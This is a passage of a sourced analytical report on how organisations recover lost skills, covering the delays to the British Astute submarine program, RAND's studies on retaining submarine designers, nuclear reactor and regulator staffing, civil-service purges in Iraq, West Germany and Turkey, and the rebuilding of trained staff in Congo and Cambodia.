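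The design began to progress after that. Barrow's staff were learning directly from people who had the skill, as the laboratories that managed to copy a laser had done. But the ministry also renegotiated the contract and began sending staff back to the yard in 2003, so it is hard to say how much the Americans contributed. Britain was fortunate that an ally had kept the skill and was willing to share it. A country can't buy such help if nobody else has the skill it lost, or if others keep it secret.

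### How much of the delay came from the gap?

By 2009 the program was £1.35 billion over the original contract price and the first boat was 57 months late, according to figures from Britain's National Audit Office that RAND cites. Not all of the overrun and delay was due to lost skills.

GEC Marconi won the contract at an unrealistically low price of £2.4 billion, below both its own first bid and the ministry's estimate. It also cut the allowance for unexpected problems from £451 million to £133 million. Part of what later looked like an overrun was therefore normal submarine costs that the original price had left out.

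Britain also failed to use some of the skill it still had. GEC Marconi won the contract over VSEL, which had designed and built nearly all of the country's nuclear submarines. GEC Marconi bought VSEL's yard at Barrow during the competition but kept its own design team near London, hundreds of kilometers away. Experienced designers who had worked on the Vanguard class never joined that team. A better contract would have brought them in, regardless of how long the gap had been.

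The payment terms made things worse. The contract paid the yard for installing set amounts of pipe, cable and ventilation, so it had a reason to install them before the designers had decided where they should go. An experienced yard would have had the same incentive.

The design also grew beyond the modest update of an existing submarine that the ministry had planned. Only four of the 13 major systems were supposed to be new, but ten ended up new or extensively modified. The submarine grew from 5,200 tons to more than 7,000, partly because it used the Vanguard's larger reactor. After signing the contract, the ministry added a sixth torpedo tube and a chamber for divers. The gap in building caused some of this growth, because old equipment that nobody makes anymore has to be redesigned.

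The gap more convincingly explains the shortage of designers, the loss of suppliers, and the yard's trouble with building and testing. Testing went badly even after the worst design problems were over. In September 2007, three months after the launch, an oil pump failed and two turbine generators ran metal on metal, damaging their bearings.

Earlier submarines are a fairer benchmark for Astute than its contract schedule. RAND estimated in 2005 that the first boat of an attack class had usually taken about ten years to design and build. Astute took more than thirteen, even counting only from the signing of the contract. The gap, the contract and the new design all contributed to the excess of at least three years. RAND warned in the same study that it would be difficult to separate the effect of the gap from the other two. In its 2011 study, RAND called the gap "a big contributor" but did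 not quantify its effect.

RAND mainly criticized the ministry and the company for not allowing for the time and money needed to rebuild the workforce. It did not conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap. VSEL's losing bid had included higher costs for suppliers that had not made submarine parts for years, so at least one company had foreseen part of the problem.

### Has the skill returned?

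The Barrow shipyard can build nuclear submarines again, but slowly. By February 2026, five of the seven Astute-class submarines had left the yard, according to Scott's *UK submarine production faces uphill climb*. The program's cost had grown to more than £12 billion. A defense minister told Parliament, in an answer reported by Langford (2026), that the sixth submarine, Agamemnon, had formally joined the navy in September 2025 but was still finishing tests in the water before its sea trials. The seventh, Achilles, was at an advanced stage of construction, and the yard was still recovering from an October 2024 fire in its assembly hall.

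In 2005 the ministry planned to deliver the first three boats 18 months apart. If Barrow had kept that pace after the first boat left in November 2009, the seventh would have left in late 2018. The fire explains only the last part of the delay. Forces News reported in *'Technical Issues' Push Back Delivery Of HMS Audacious* that unspecified technical problems had already delayed the fourth boat, Audacious, by 17 months. Problems found on that boat then delayed the fifth, according to Shephard Media's *Anson submarine build affected by Audacious issues*.

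The pace is only an indirect measure of skill, because the government approved the later boats one at a time and Barrow is now also building the Dreadnought class, which will replace the Vanguards. Still, the yard took about thirteen years from the Astute contract to recover the ability to build a working submarine, and 29 years after the contract it was not yet delivering submarines at the planned rate.

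The ministry's recovery is harder to judge. By 2011 it had more than 30 people at Barrow on the Astute program, and it took back responsibility for the design from the fourth boat onward. But according to Forces News' *UK's Nuclear Weapons Programme £1.3bn Over Budget, Watchdog Warns*, the National Audit Office later found a lack of technical skills in the ministry after examining building work at three nuclear sites. Contractors there had begun building before the designs were ready, which was also one of the main mistakes on Astute.

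An official told a UK Parliament committee that the ministry was also rebuilding the ability to produce nuclear fuel, and that older forecasts of the nuclear program's cost had not included this work.

The UK government says Britain's military nuclear work now supports about 47,600 jobs and will need around 65,000 workers by 2030. The workforce must therefore grow by more than a third in a few years, and experienced staff will have to train newcomers while building the Dreadnoughts and preparing for the next attack submarine, which Britain is developing with Australia and the United States. The FAA's trainees fared worst when too many arrived at once, and Barrow could face the same problem.

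### Is it cheaper to keep designers who have nothing to design?

A government that expects a gap in building can pay specialists to stay, or let them go and rebuild the workforce later. RAND analyzed both options, first for Britain and then for the United States.

RAND's 2005 study estimated that Britain would have to keep at least about 200 engineers and draftsmen working on submarines nearly all the time to retain the ability to design a nuclear submarine. This "design core" would cost about £15 million a year. Some specialties, such as marine engineering, would need around two dozen people, and others only a few. Designing a new missile submarine would require about 750 designers at its busiest, six years into the work. The yard would build up to that number by borrowing people from other ship projects and then hiring, but it could not borrow the leaders, who take 10 to 15 years to develop.

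The hardest part of the plan is giving the core the real work it needs to keep its skills. Designers can improve the current class, but most improvements involve electronics, so hull designers get little practice. They can sketch future submarines, but this usually occupies only 25 to 50 people. A team also learns less from a design that nobody will build, because it never finds out which of its ideas would have failed.

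Keeping the core group of designers for fifteen years would have cost about £225 million, so it would have paid for itself if it had prevented a sixth of the £1.35 billion Astute overrun. This comparison is rough because it ignores inflation and because keeping designers would not have preserved the skills of the welders and testers.

The American study, RAND's *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), used a more detailed method. For the first time since nuclear submarines began, the US Navy had no new submarine to design after the Virginia class. The researchers assumed that the next design would start in 2014 and take 35 million hours of work over 15 years. They simulated what would happen if a shipyard kept different numbers of designers until the design work began.

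Keeping more designers during the gap costs more in wages, but keeping fewer means the yard has to pay for dismissals, hiring and training. Newcomers also work more slowly, so the design takes more hours and finishes later. Adding up these costs for each workforce size shows which is cheapest overall.

For Electric Boat, the cheapest option was to keep 800 workers. This would avoid a delay of about three years and cost about 10 percent less than letting the workforce shrink and then rebuilding it. For Newport News, the other American submarine yard, the cheapest option was to keep 1,050 workers, which would save 36 percent. Each yard's figures are based on that yard designing the new submarine.

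It is unclear how many of the 800 would have been idle. The study's summary calls them "extra" people, but *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007), a short account of the same research, includes in the 800 the staff the yard would need anyway for its remaining work. If the short account is right, the yard would have had to find work for fewer than 800 people.

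The 10 percent saving is also uncertain. The researchers said their model's estimates were not good enough for a budget, and much of their data came from the two yards, which stood to be paid for keeping the designers. Assuming the new submarine was 30 percent easier or harder to design changed the best number of designers to keep by 20 to 30 percent in most cases. Avoiding the three-year delay is at least as strong a reason to keep them, and it matters more if the old submarines are wearing out.

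The researchers' first recommendation was to avoid the gap. If the Navy started the next design in 2009 and spread the work over 20 years, neither yard would need to keep anyone idle, and the total cost could be lower still. But parts of the design might be out of date by the time the submarine was launched.

Schank and colleagues also estimated that keeping enough of the Navy's own engineers, who are public employees, at its main ship research center in Carderock, Maryland, would cost $30 million to $35 million a year during the gap. The American plan thus aimed to protect the government's expertise as well as the shipyards', which Britain had not done in the 1990s.

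### When the shortage starts in the universities

All these plans work only if there are engineers to hire. Electric Boat can train a mechanical engineer to work on submarines, but it depends on universities for people who already understand reactor physics and radiation shielding.

American universities cut back their nuclear teaching after power companies stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, and several closed their nuclear engineering departments or merged them with others. Around 2000, fewer than 200 students a year earned a bachelor's degree in nuclear engineering. The number had roughly tripled by the mid-2010s, but then fell again. About 25 university research reactors remain, down from more than 60 at the peak, so fewer students can practice on a real one.

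A shortage of graduates adds years because the stages of training have to happen in order. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2027 will graduate in 2031. If that student then needs 10 to 15 years to become a leading submarine designer, they will reach that level between 2041 and 2046. A university that has closed its department has to hire professors first. If there are too few, some students must spend about five more years on a doctorate before they can teach the rest. Students also choose subjects based on the jobs they expect to find, so if a government stops ordering submarines or reactors, the number of graduates can stay low for years after orders resume.

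The delay affects only part of the workforce. Most of the skills RAND lists for designing a nuclear submarine are also needed for other ships. The exceptions include nuclear propulsion, radiation shielding and noise control. A yard can hire physicists and retrain them for some of this work, and former naval reactor operators already know much of it.

Britain is trying to expand every stage of its training at once. According to a government statement published by the UK Parliament, the civil and military nuclear industries will together invest at least £763 million in skills, jobs and education by 2030. The plan is to create more than 5,000 apprenticeships, double the number of graduates over four years and fund more than 400 specialist PhDs. The UK government's *A National Endeavour* reports that the main contractors have opened nuclear skills academies at Barrow, Plymouth and Derby. The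 apprentices will help soonest, because they can learn at the yard while they work. Most of the PhD students will not finish until about 2030 and will then still have to learn the job.

### Building reactors after a long pause

Civilian reactor projects have had similar trouble. France started building a reactor in 1991 and did not start another until December 2007, when the national power company, EDF, began Flamanville 3 in Normandy. EDF planned to open it in 2012 but did not connect it to the grid until December 2024.

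Welding was one of the main problems. Some welds in the pipes that carry steam from the reactor did not meet the required standard, and in 2019 the French safety authority told EDF to redo eight of them that were very hard to reach. That year Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker Peugeot, reviewed the project for EDF. He blamed problems much like those on Astute: a general loss of skills in the industry, but also unrealistic early estimates, poor management and a design that was far from complete when building began.

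Builders poured the first concrete for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2013, after more than three decades in which the United States had started almost none. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost. Work had begun before the detailed design was finished, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactors and was managing construction, went bankrupt in 2017. In 2021 federal inspectors found that builders had not kept some safety cables far enough from other cables, and that the owner's checks had not caught and corrected this promptly.

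A missed cable fault suggests a shortage of experienced supervisors as well as electricians. Supervisors take longer to replace because they usually have to learn a trade and then see several projects through, and a long pause leaves them no projects to learn from. The delay in either case cannot be divided neatly between lost skill and bad planning. Lost skill may have caused some of the bad planning, because experienced supervisors and project managers are the people most likely to object when a company proposes to start building without a finished design.

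### The regulator's staff

The people who check reactors can be in short supply too. In the United States they work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and, unlike most of the builders, are public employees. In July 2024 President Biden signed a law that let the NRC hire some specialists faster and pay them more, because Congress expected many applications for new kinds of reactor. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to reorganize and cut staff, though it could still add people in some areas, including the licensing of new reactors.

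The agency's headcount could therefore stay the same while it lost experienced inspectors and hired new licensing reviewers. The agency was already short of qualified nuclear material inspectors before the order.

The 2025 order also required the NRC to decide on applications to build and operate new reactors within 18 months. The agency's entry-level inspectors train for two years. If new reviewers take as long, someone hired on the day an application arrives will still be in training when the decision is due. The agency would have to hire reviewers before it knew how many applications it would get, much as a submarine yard has to keep designers before it has a submarine order.

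## How did states recover after purging their civil servants?

West Germany recovered from the purge of its civil servants after 1945 mainly by rehiring the dismissed officials. Iraq removed its senior officials in 2003, and four years later the ministries that ran its basic services were spending only about a tenth of their investment budgets. Turkey began dismissing teachers and police officers in 2016 and replaced most of them within about a year, but in 2019 exam results still seemed to be suffering in the districts that had lost the most teachers.

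In a purge, the government chooses whom to remove by their politics, party membership or ancestry, and it usually applies a similar test to new hires. Recovery is hard to date because purges tend to follow wars and coups, which also do damage. None of these cases has anything like the FAA's certification records, so the measures below are proxies.

| | Iraq, from 2003 | West Germany, from 1945 | Turkey, 2016–18 |
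|---|---|---|---|
| Number removed | Tens of thousands | Tens of thousands | About 126,000 |
| Who they were | Senior Baath Party members, and managers who belonged to the party | Officials, judges, teachers and police with Nazi pasts | Mostly ordinary staff, especially teachers and police |
| What suffered | Budgeting, buying and many other functions | Ministries ran short of qualified staff | Exam results |
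| How posts were refilled | Some exemptions, and appointments under sectarian influence | Largely with the dismissed officials | Largely with new staff on contracts |
| When capacity returned | Not by 2007, by share of investment budget spent | Probably in the 1950s, judging by the officials' return | Headcount by 2017, exam results not by 2019 |

### Iraq: a missing layer of managers

The American-led occupation of Iraq began removing members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party in May 2003. Its first order dismissed everyone in the party's top four ranks and banned them from public jobs, according to the Middle East Institute's *De-Bathification in Iraq*. It also dismissed party members of any rank who worked in the top three layers of management, including those in schools, hospitals and state companies. A second order dissolved the army and the defense ministry.

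Nobody knows exactly how many Iraqi civil servants lost their jobs. The UK Home Office reports that Iraq's de-Baathification commission estimated that 150,000 full party members had worked in the civil service, but the order did not cover all of them. The *Conclusions* of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, put the number affected in the tens of thousands. Iraq had about 2.2 million government workers in 2007, according to GAO's *Stabilizing and Rebuilding Iraq* (2007), so the purge probably removed fewer than one in twenty.

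That small share included much of the management. Lord Walker, who headed the British armed forces at the time, told the Iraq Inquiry that Iraq had lost "a complete layer of administrative competence." A RAND report cited by the inquiry counted 10,000 departures in the first three months and noted that this was fewer than the number of senior jobs that change hands when a new US president takes office. The comparison is misleading because a new president keeps the career officials who know how the departments work, while many such officials in Iraq had to leave.

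In Iraq, some purged civil servants returned to their jobs. The purge affected 18,000 people in the education ministry, 11,000 of whom later received exemptions, according to official figures in Informed Comment's *De-Baathification Statistics* (2005). But ministries could not rely on keeping returning staff. The Iraq Inquiry found that in November 2003 the occupation authorities gave control of the purge to Iraqi politicians on the Governing Council, whose commission cancelled all the exemptions granted under the first order.

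The best available measure of what Iraq's ministries could do is how much of their investment budgets they spent, since spending them takes people who can plan projects, run tenders and supervise contractors. The ministries responsible for essential services spent 14 percent in 2005, 13 percent in 2006 and 11 percent in 2007, according to GAO figures reported by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. ENR's *Iraq GAO Questions Rebuilding Progress* reports that the US government disputed GAO's numbers, saying Iraq had spent 24 percent of its 2007 capital budget by mid-July, while GAO found 4.4 percent by August. Even 24 percent would have been far behind schedule halfway through the year.

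The purge was only one cause of the low spending. GAO's 2008 report *Stabilizing and Rebuilding Iraq* lists a shortage of trained staff alongside weak budgeting systems and violence. There is also no comparable spending figure from before the invasion. The defense ministry, which the occupation had dissolved and then rebuilt, did even worse than the service ministries. By November 2006 it had spent about 1 percent of that year's budget for weapons, ammunition and vehicles, according to GAO's *Stabilizing Iraq*. This fits the idea that losing a whole ministry does more damage than losing its managers, though arms may also have been harder to buy than pipes or generators.

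The International Center for Transitional Justice, which advises countries on dealing with past abuses, found in *A Bitter Legacy* (2013) that the purge had contributed to severe instability in the government and army up to the 2010 elections. It also found that reforms begun in 2008 had not fully taken hold by 2012.

### West Germany: the officials return

After Germany's defeat in 1945, the Allies dismissed or suspended tens of thousands of officials, judges, teachers, soldiers and police officers. The Americans were especially strict, according to The Insider. The military governments generally barred Nazi activists from public service for life.

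Most of the civil servants purged in West Germany were banned for only a few years. By 1951 the country was short of qualified staff, and many voters wanted to leave the past behind. That year its parliament, the Bundestag, passed a law that restored the position of most former civil servants of the Nazi state. The FDP, a liberal party, then proposed extending the law to long-serving soldiers who had been promised civil service jobs, as the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes zur Regelung der Rechtsverhältnisse* records.

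The German Supreme Court also ruled that the Allies had only suspended these officials, so they were entitled to seniority and pensions for the years they had missed. Most were already back in office by then, according to JTA's *German Court Rules on Reinstatement of Dismissed Nazi Officials*.

A study of the West German interior ministry found that the share of staff who had belonged to the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force, peaked at 45 percent in 1961. Bösch, one of the researchers, told The Local that the ministry had tolerated these people more than it had sought them out. It hired only people with legal training, which often left it little choice in that generation.

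There seems to be no measure of output that would date the recovery more precisely. The shortage that led to the 1951 law suggests that capacity had not fully returned six years after the dismissals began, although the war had also killed many officials. Once the ministries were willing to take the old staff back, they could refill posts without waiting for anyone to train, because the officials had been away for a few years at most and were returning to much the same legal system.

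### Turkey: new staff, lower scores

In July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Erdoğan. He blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher who had once been his ally. They deny involvement.

The government then dismissed public employees by emergency decree, printing their names in the official gazette. Bodrumlu (2024) collected 129,093 of these dismissals for a master's thesis at Sabancı University, *The Role of Bureaucratic Purges in Shaping Public Service Provision*. The official total, after 3,733 reinstatements, is 125,678, or about 3.5 percent of public employees. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, a rights group run by Turkish exiles, puts the total at about 150,000 in *Turkey’s post-coup crackdown, 10 years on* (2026), including people whom institutions dismissed without a decree.

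Turkey's education ministry lost 28,162 people, mostly teachers, on September 1, 2016, less than three weeks before the school year began. It was the largest single loss of the purge. At first the purge seemed to do little harm. bne IntelliNews' *Turkish purges could cause long-term damage* reported that autumn that schools had opened on time and the finance ministry was still collecting taxes.

Headcount recovered quickly in Turkey. The education ministry counted about 863,000 teachers in the school year before the purge and 882,000 halfway through the next one. The number of police officers fell from 257,503 in 2015 to 250,738 in 2016, then passed 260,000 in 2017. Many of the new employees were on contracts rather than in permanent posts. Across the state, contract staff increased from about 154,000 in March 2016 to 350,000 in December 2018.

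Bodrumlu tested whether the replacements did the job as well, using the national exam that Turkish pupils take to get into high school. For each district and year from 2013 to 2019, he took the lowest score that won a place at the district's most selective school. He then compared how these scores changed in districts that lost many education staff and in districts that lost few. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed advantage a district had and any change that affected the whole country. His main equation was:

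score = district effect + year effect + β × dismissals + controls + error

Dismissals are counted per 1,000 school-age children, and the controls include illiteracy and night-time brightness, a rough guide to local wealth. The estimate of β was −0.051 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). In a simpler version, scores fell by 0.15 standard deviations more in districts with above-median dismissals than in the rest, which would move a district from the middle of the national ranking to about the 44th percentile.

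If the same comparison stops in 2017, the drop is only 0.10 standard deviations, so the harm may have grown over time, perhaps because children spent more years with inexperienced teachers. But in 2018 the ministry stopped using exam scores for admission to most high schools, so the later results come from a smaller and probably unusual group of schools.

Other things could explain part of the fall in scores. The emergency decrees closed 934 private educational institutions, many of which may have been in the same districts as the dismissed teachers. Gülen's followers had stolen exam questions for their members for years, and if the purge ended that, scores would have dropped without anyone learning less. Dismissed teachers may also have moved away with their own children, who were probably good students. The thesis makes a reasonable case that the purge harmed schools, but the size of the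 effect is uncertain.

### Waldinger's comparison of scientists and buildings

An earlier German purge left a much longer record. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from the universities, and a decade later Allied bombs destroyed many of the buildings. The economist Fabian Waldinger used both events to study whether scientific output depends more on people or on facilities.

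*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) measured how output changed in departments that lost more scientists or buildings, compared with those that lost fewer. No department chose the dismissals or the bombing, which hit some departments hard and spared others. Comparing strong and weak departments can't separate the effect of scientists from that of laboratories, because successful departments attract both good scientists and good laboratories.

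| Loss | Short-run fall in output | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of a department's scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Yes |
| 10 percent of its buildings | 0.05 standard deviations | No |

Losing people did four times as much damage as losing the same share of buildings. The bombed departments had caught up by the early 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost half a century after the dismissals began. Losing star scientists was especially harmful. The damage probably lasted so long partly because good scientists attract other good scientists, so a department that lost its best people had trouble hiring equally good ones.

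Waldinger's fifty-year figure describes university departments and shouldn't be applied to purged ministries. He compared departments with each other, and a department can trail its rivals long after its own research has passed its pre-purge level. Universities also compete for talent more than tax offices do. A few exceptional people produce much of the best science, whereas most administrative work needs many competent people following the same procedures. Many of the dismissed scientists had also left the country, while West Germany's officials were mostly still there and looking for work.

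The finding applies better to the small groups of specialists on whom an agency's judgment depends, such as the roughly 50 good weapons designers the United States had in the late 1980s. In any agency, senior staff also choose and train their juniors. If weaker staff take over the hiring, the quality of recruits may stay low even after every post is filled.

### What a purge takes besides skill

The FAA lost most of its controllers in 1981 but kept about 3,000 supervisors, who could direct traffic and knew how each facility worked. Iraq instead kept most of its clerks and removed the managers above them. Those managers knew much of their ministries' history, such as which contractors had failed before and what earlier governments had promised. A ministry can promote a capable deputy in a day, but the deputy may not know this history.

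Loyalty tests then leave agencies with fewer qualified people to choose from. Turkey began choosing contract teachers partly by interview, and a left-wing teachers' union, Eğitim-Sen, objected that this would let the ruling party put its supporters into the schools. In Iraq, GAO found that sectarian influence over ministry leaders and staff was hindering efforts to build a professional civil service. Agencies also can't easily rehire the people they dismissed. In a survey of 1,629 people purged in Turkey, nearly two-thirds had been unable to find a job registered with the social security system, and an acquittal often did not end their exclusion, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s post-coup purge created a decade of ‘civil death,’ rights group says*. The respondents may not be typical, since people who had suffered most had more reason to answer.

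A purge also changes how the remaining staff behave. Fear can make people work harder, and one study that Bodrumlu cites treats Stalin's purges partly as a way to get more labor out of workers. But frightened officials also tell their superiors what those superiors want to hear. Bodrumlu also cites research by He and Wu in which Chinese local officials who had survived the purges of the 1950s exaggerated their harvests to show loyalty, which made the famine that followed worse. Output figures from a recently purged service therefore deserve more suspicion than figures from one that lost its staff to a hiring freeze.

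In Iraq the loss of trust extended to the public, which slowed the rebuilding. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the purge remained a major grievance among Sunni Arabs and helped sustain the insurgency as late as 2007. The violence kept ministry staff from attending training, cut American advisers off from the people they were supposed to help, and drove skilled professionals abroad. The United States provided $140 million in fiscal 2007 to build up the ministries' skills, but the ministries spent a smaller share of their investment budgets that year than the year before.

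### Was the old capacity worth restoring?

Defenders of a purge can argue that the old service was incompetent or abusive, so restoring it was never the goal. The public is better off when a secret police force loses half its capacity. The Nazi and Baathist states had used officials to persecute their own citizens. In Turkey, Gülen's followers in the police and courts had helped prosecute senior army officers in mass trials that Erdoğan benefited from and later disowned.

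Turkish crime figures give this reply some support. Bodrumlu found no evidence that crime rose more in provinces where the government had dismissed more police officers, and property crime fell. But the test covered only the 2,360 officers dismissed by one decree in August 2016, because later decrees did not say where officers had worked. The government had also been moving suspected Gülenists out of important police posts since late 2013, so it had already replaced many of them. A police force with fewer officers may also record fewer of the crimes that occur.

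The argument is weaker for teachers and budget officers, whose work any government needs, and it can't justify removing people who had done nothing wrong. ICTJ mainly criticized the Iraqi purge for dismissing people because of their party rank rather than their behavior, and recommended vetting individuals by clear criteria instead. Vetting takes longer and needs good records, which Iraq lacked. Sparing the fourth rank of the party was a cruder remedy, but it was available at once, and the Iraq Inquiry judged that it could have made the purge far less damaging.

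West Germany took the opposite risk and employed experienced administrators with Nazi pasts. Almost half the staff of its interior ministry had once belonged to a Nazi militia. East Germany relied on such people much less, but former Nazis still made up 14 percent of its interior ministry staff, which surprised the researchers because the communist government had boasted of a thorough purge. East Germany's example does not show that a cleaner break produces a better service, because its interior ministry went on to police another dictatorship.

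## What happened when almost no trained officials remained?

In Congo in 1960 and Cambodia in 1979, several public services lost almost everyone who could do senior work or teach it. Foreign specialists restarted some of Congo's essential services within weeks or months, while Cambodia's health service relied heavily on partly trained survivors to teach beginners. Full training still took years. Congo's first class of administrators needed about four, and a new Cambodian doctor would need eight at today's course length. Decades later Cambodia was still short of doctors, and Congo's school for administrators still drew on Belgian help. War, poverty and politics contributed to this, but how much is unknown.

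West Germany rehired most of its old officials after its purge, but Congo and Cambodia could not. Most of Congo's had gone home to Belgium, and many of Cambodia's were dead.

### Who was left in Congo?

What is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo became independent from Belgium on June 30, 1960. Belgians held nearly all the senior and technical posts. At talks that January, Congolese delegates had proposed that Belgian officials who stayed become advisers and technicians, according to AfricaMuseum, a Belgian museum. But in July the army mutinied, order broke down, and thousands of Belgians left.

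The United Nations, which ran a large aid operation in the country, described the losses in *United Nations Civilian Operations in the Congo* (1961).

| Service | European specialists before | Remaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | About 760 doctors | About 200 |
| Post office | 175 officials | 1 |
| Telecommunications | About 328 technicians | 24 by October 1960 |
| Weather service | 61 specialists | 18 |
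| Agriculture | 237 engineers | None at first; 17 agronomists returned |

About three-quarters of the doctors left, according to UN figures, which is roughly the share of certified controllers that the FAA lost in 1981. The post office and the agriculture department came much closer to having no experienced staff left. Popular accounts make the medical losses look worse than the UN figures do. Time reported that all but 100 of 1,200 Belgian doctors fled within a week, but the World Health Organization (1960) had counted only 703 doctors in the whole country in 1958.

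Few Congolese had the training to take over. The country had a handful of college graduates, one agricultural engineer and no Congolese doctor. A course at a Jesuit mission had trained 34 administrators between 1951 and 1956, according to the history blog Kosubaawate (2026). Ministries promoted clerks and bookkeepers to run whole departments. They knew some of the paperwork, but almost no Congolese had ever held a position of responsibility.

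### Foreign staff and short courses

UN agencies and Red Cross societies sent specialists to do the most urgent jobs themselves and train Congolese colleagues as they worked. These specialists were far fewer than the people they replaced. The UN thought Congo's secondary schools might need 1,500 new teachers and agreed to recruit up to 500. By mid-March 1961, 69 had arrived, and Haiti supplied nearly half of those who stayed. About a third of the teachers the UN recruited had refused to go because of the violence. The UN also aimed for about 200 foreign doctors, which it considered the minimum for basic coverage.

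Services had to drop part of their work. Many districts had no doctor. The weather service gave up most of its research, and its forecasters at the main airport at first worked only from 4 a.m. to 6 p.m. The post office kept letters moving out of the capital, but untrained staff handled its money orders and accounts, and the UN feared this would lead to fraud.

The UN preferred to train people inside Congo. By June 1961 about 640 people had finished its courses, which varied greatly in length.

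| Course | Length | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural field staff (refresher) | About 1 week | 39 |
| Senior civil servants | 2 months, afternoons only | About 300 |
| Post office officials | 4½ months | 63 |
| Labor ministry officials | 5 months | 34 |
| Air traffic controllers | About 1 year | 27 |
| National School of Law and Administration | 4 years | 180 |

For two months, the senior civil servants studied public finance, constitutional law, statistics and administration in the afternoons and ran their departments for the rest of the day. They could learn some of the explicit knowledge they needed in that time, but they had to learn the rest by doing the job.

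The National School was the first serious attempt to train a full cohort. It opened in February 1961. Students took a preparatory year, two years of specialized study and a year of practical training, so the first class could not finish before 1964. The Ford Foundation, an American charity, paid the teachers' salaries in the first year, and the UN supplied more teachers, according to Kosubaawate.

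Congo got its first sizable group of doctors by retraining its medical assistants, who already had six years of medical education and needed another three or four to qualify as doctors. According to a 1962 World Health Organization photo caption, 108 of them were studying at five French universities, while only two Congolese doctors were working in Congo. The man in the photograph, Martin Tshishimbi, had studied for six years and worked for three before going to France, and he expected to graduate in 1963. The first of these doctors could therefore qualify three years after independence only because their training had begun about a decade earlier. Sending them abroad also took the most highly trained Congolese medical staff out of the hospitals while they studied.

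### Air traffic control recovered faster

Almost 100 Belgian technicians had helped run Congo's civil aviation, and only a handful stayed. Specialists from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, were working at the main airport in Leopoldville, now Kinshasa, by July 27, 1960, less than four weeks after independence. By the following May they had worked at nine airports, though violence or obstruction had forced them out of two. Domestic flights at Leopoldville rose from 99 a month in August 1960 to 390 in May 1961.

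Three ICAO instructors began training 27 Congolese controllers in January 1961. They hoped that the ten most promising would start as assistant controllers by the end of the year and that the others would qualify in 1962. Instructors on a civil aviation course reported that their Congolese students regularly earned higher marks than students who had taken it in other countries.

Imported controllers restored the service well before Congolese controllers could run it alone. The planned one to two years was for assistant controllers, who are not fully proficient, so it is not directly comparable with the three years that US controllers take on average. The work was probably also easier to learn, because Leopoldville handled only about 16 flights a day in May 1961. Foreign controllers already knew most of the procedures because of ICAO's international standards. The UN also had a strong reason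 to put aviation first, since it was moving troops and food by air.

Telecommunications had outside experts almost as early, with 33 technicians in the country by the end of August 1960, but local staff were harder to train. The Belgians had employed Congolese workers only as operators and in other routine jobs, so they lacked the schooling needed for a technical course. In agriculture, the country's only degree course for engineers had six professors but only six students, three of them Congolese. Outside teachers helped fastest where their students were already partly trained, as the medical assistants were.

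The shortage of students began in the secondary schools. Congolese secondary schools had only 742 pupils in their upper classes in 1959–60. The UN estimated that replacing the European secondary teachers would take at least 250 new teachers a year for ten years. If all 742 pupils had become teachers, they would have met that need for about three years, and none would have been left for medicine, engineering or government.

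### How Cambodia trained beginners with beginners

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, ruled Cambodia from 1975 until Vietnamese troops drove it out in January 1979. About a quarter of the population died, many from hunger, disease or forced labor. The regime targeted educated people and closed the only medical school.

The most detailed figures are for medicine. Forty-five doctors, 26 pharmacists, 28 dentists and 128 medical students survived, according to *Is enhancing the professionalism of healthcare providers critical to tackling antimicrobial resistance*. *Strengthening Faculty Development through Regional and Global Collaboration* puts the number of doctors below 45 and adds that 20 of them had taken refuge abroad, so Cambodia may have had only about 25 doctors.

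Figures for other professions are less reliable. The Diplomat (2018) says the regime killed more than 90 percent of the financial and educated elite but gives no source. The Independent, citing the University of Phnom Penh, reports that 87 of a thousand academics survived, whereas the first medical paper says no professors in any subject remained in the country. Both could be true if the survivors were junior or had left. DC-Cam, a Cambodian research center, reports that educated people survived by pretending to be illiterate, so early counts may also have missed some who were still afraid to reveal their education.

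Cambodia's medical school reopened in 1980. A basic medical qualification there now takes eight years. If the course had been that long in 1980, the first new class would have finished in 1988, though the surviving students could have qualified sooner. The government wanted to train many other health workers quickly. A health manager quoted in *Evolution of policies on human resources for health* recalled the slogan of the time, "the one with more knowledge trained the one with no knowledge." Provincial health departments chose students and sent them back to their home districts after training.

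The manager defended the method because it put at least one or two trained people in a local clinic. But there were few expert trainers, the courses were out of date, and nobody coordinated them. *A Comprehensive Framework for Human Resources for Health System Development* reports that a 1993 survey found 22,000 health workers of varying ability, almost all unregistered, in 59 job categories. The health ministry then tried to reduce the categories to 29. Cambodia had restored the number of health workers within 14 years, but it still had to find out what many of them could do.

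It kept using shorter courses where the need was greatest. In the 1990s it trained some nurses and midwives in one year and others in three, as *Analysis of strategies to attract and retain rural health workers* describes. In 2003, many hospitals and health centers, especially rural ones, still did not meet staffing standards.

### How much of the damage came from lost skill?

The effect of lost skill is clearest in the first weeks. A hospital without a doctor or an airport without a controller cannot work normally, whatever else is happening in the country. Over the following years, it becomes much harder to separate the effect of lost skill from the effects of other events.

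In Congo, violence drove out trained local workers as well as Belgians. By June 1961 the weather service had 129 observers, down from 280, and many of those who had left were Congolese fleeing ethnic conflict. Katanga, the province that contributed most to government revenue, had broken away. The UN expected the rest of the country to spend about 12 billion francs a year and collect at most 3.5 billion, so even a fully trained civil service would have been short of money.

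Foreign interference also slowed the rebuilding. The UN complained that Belgian advisers who returned in November 1960 had discouraged Congo's aviation department from accepting its help. This is only the UN's account, and the UN was competing with the Belgians to advise the same government. Foreign mercenaries in Katanga were a separate problem. In September 1963, UN military advisers still thought Congo's army and police could not take full responsibility for public order, according to the UN's *Rapport annuel du Secrétaire général sur l'activité de l'Organisation* (1964). The UN's military operation ended in June 1964, but its civilian aid continued.

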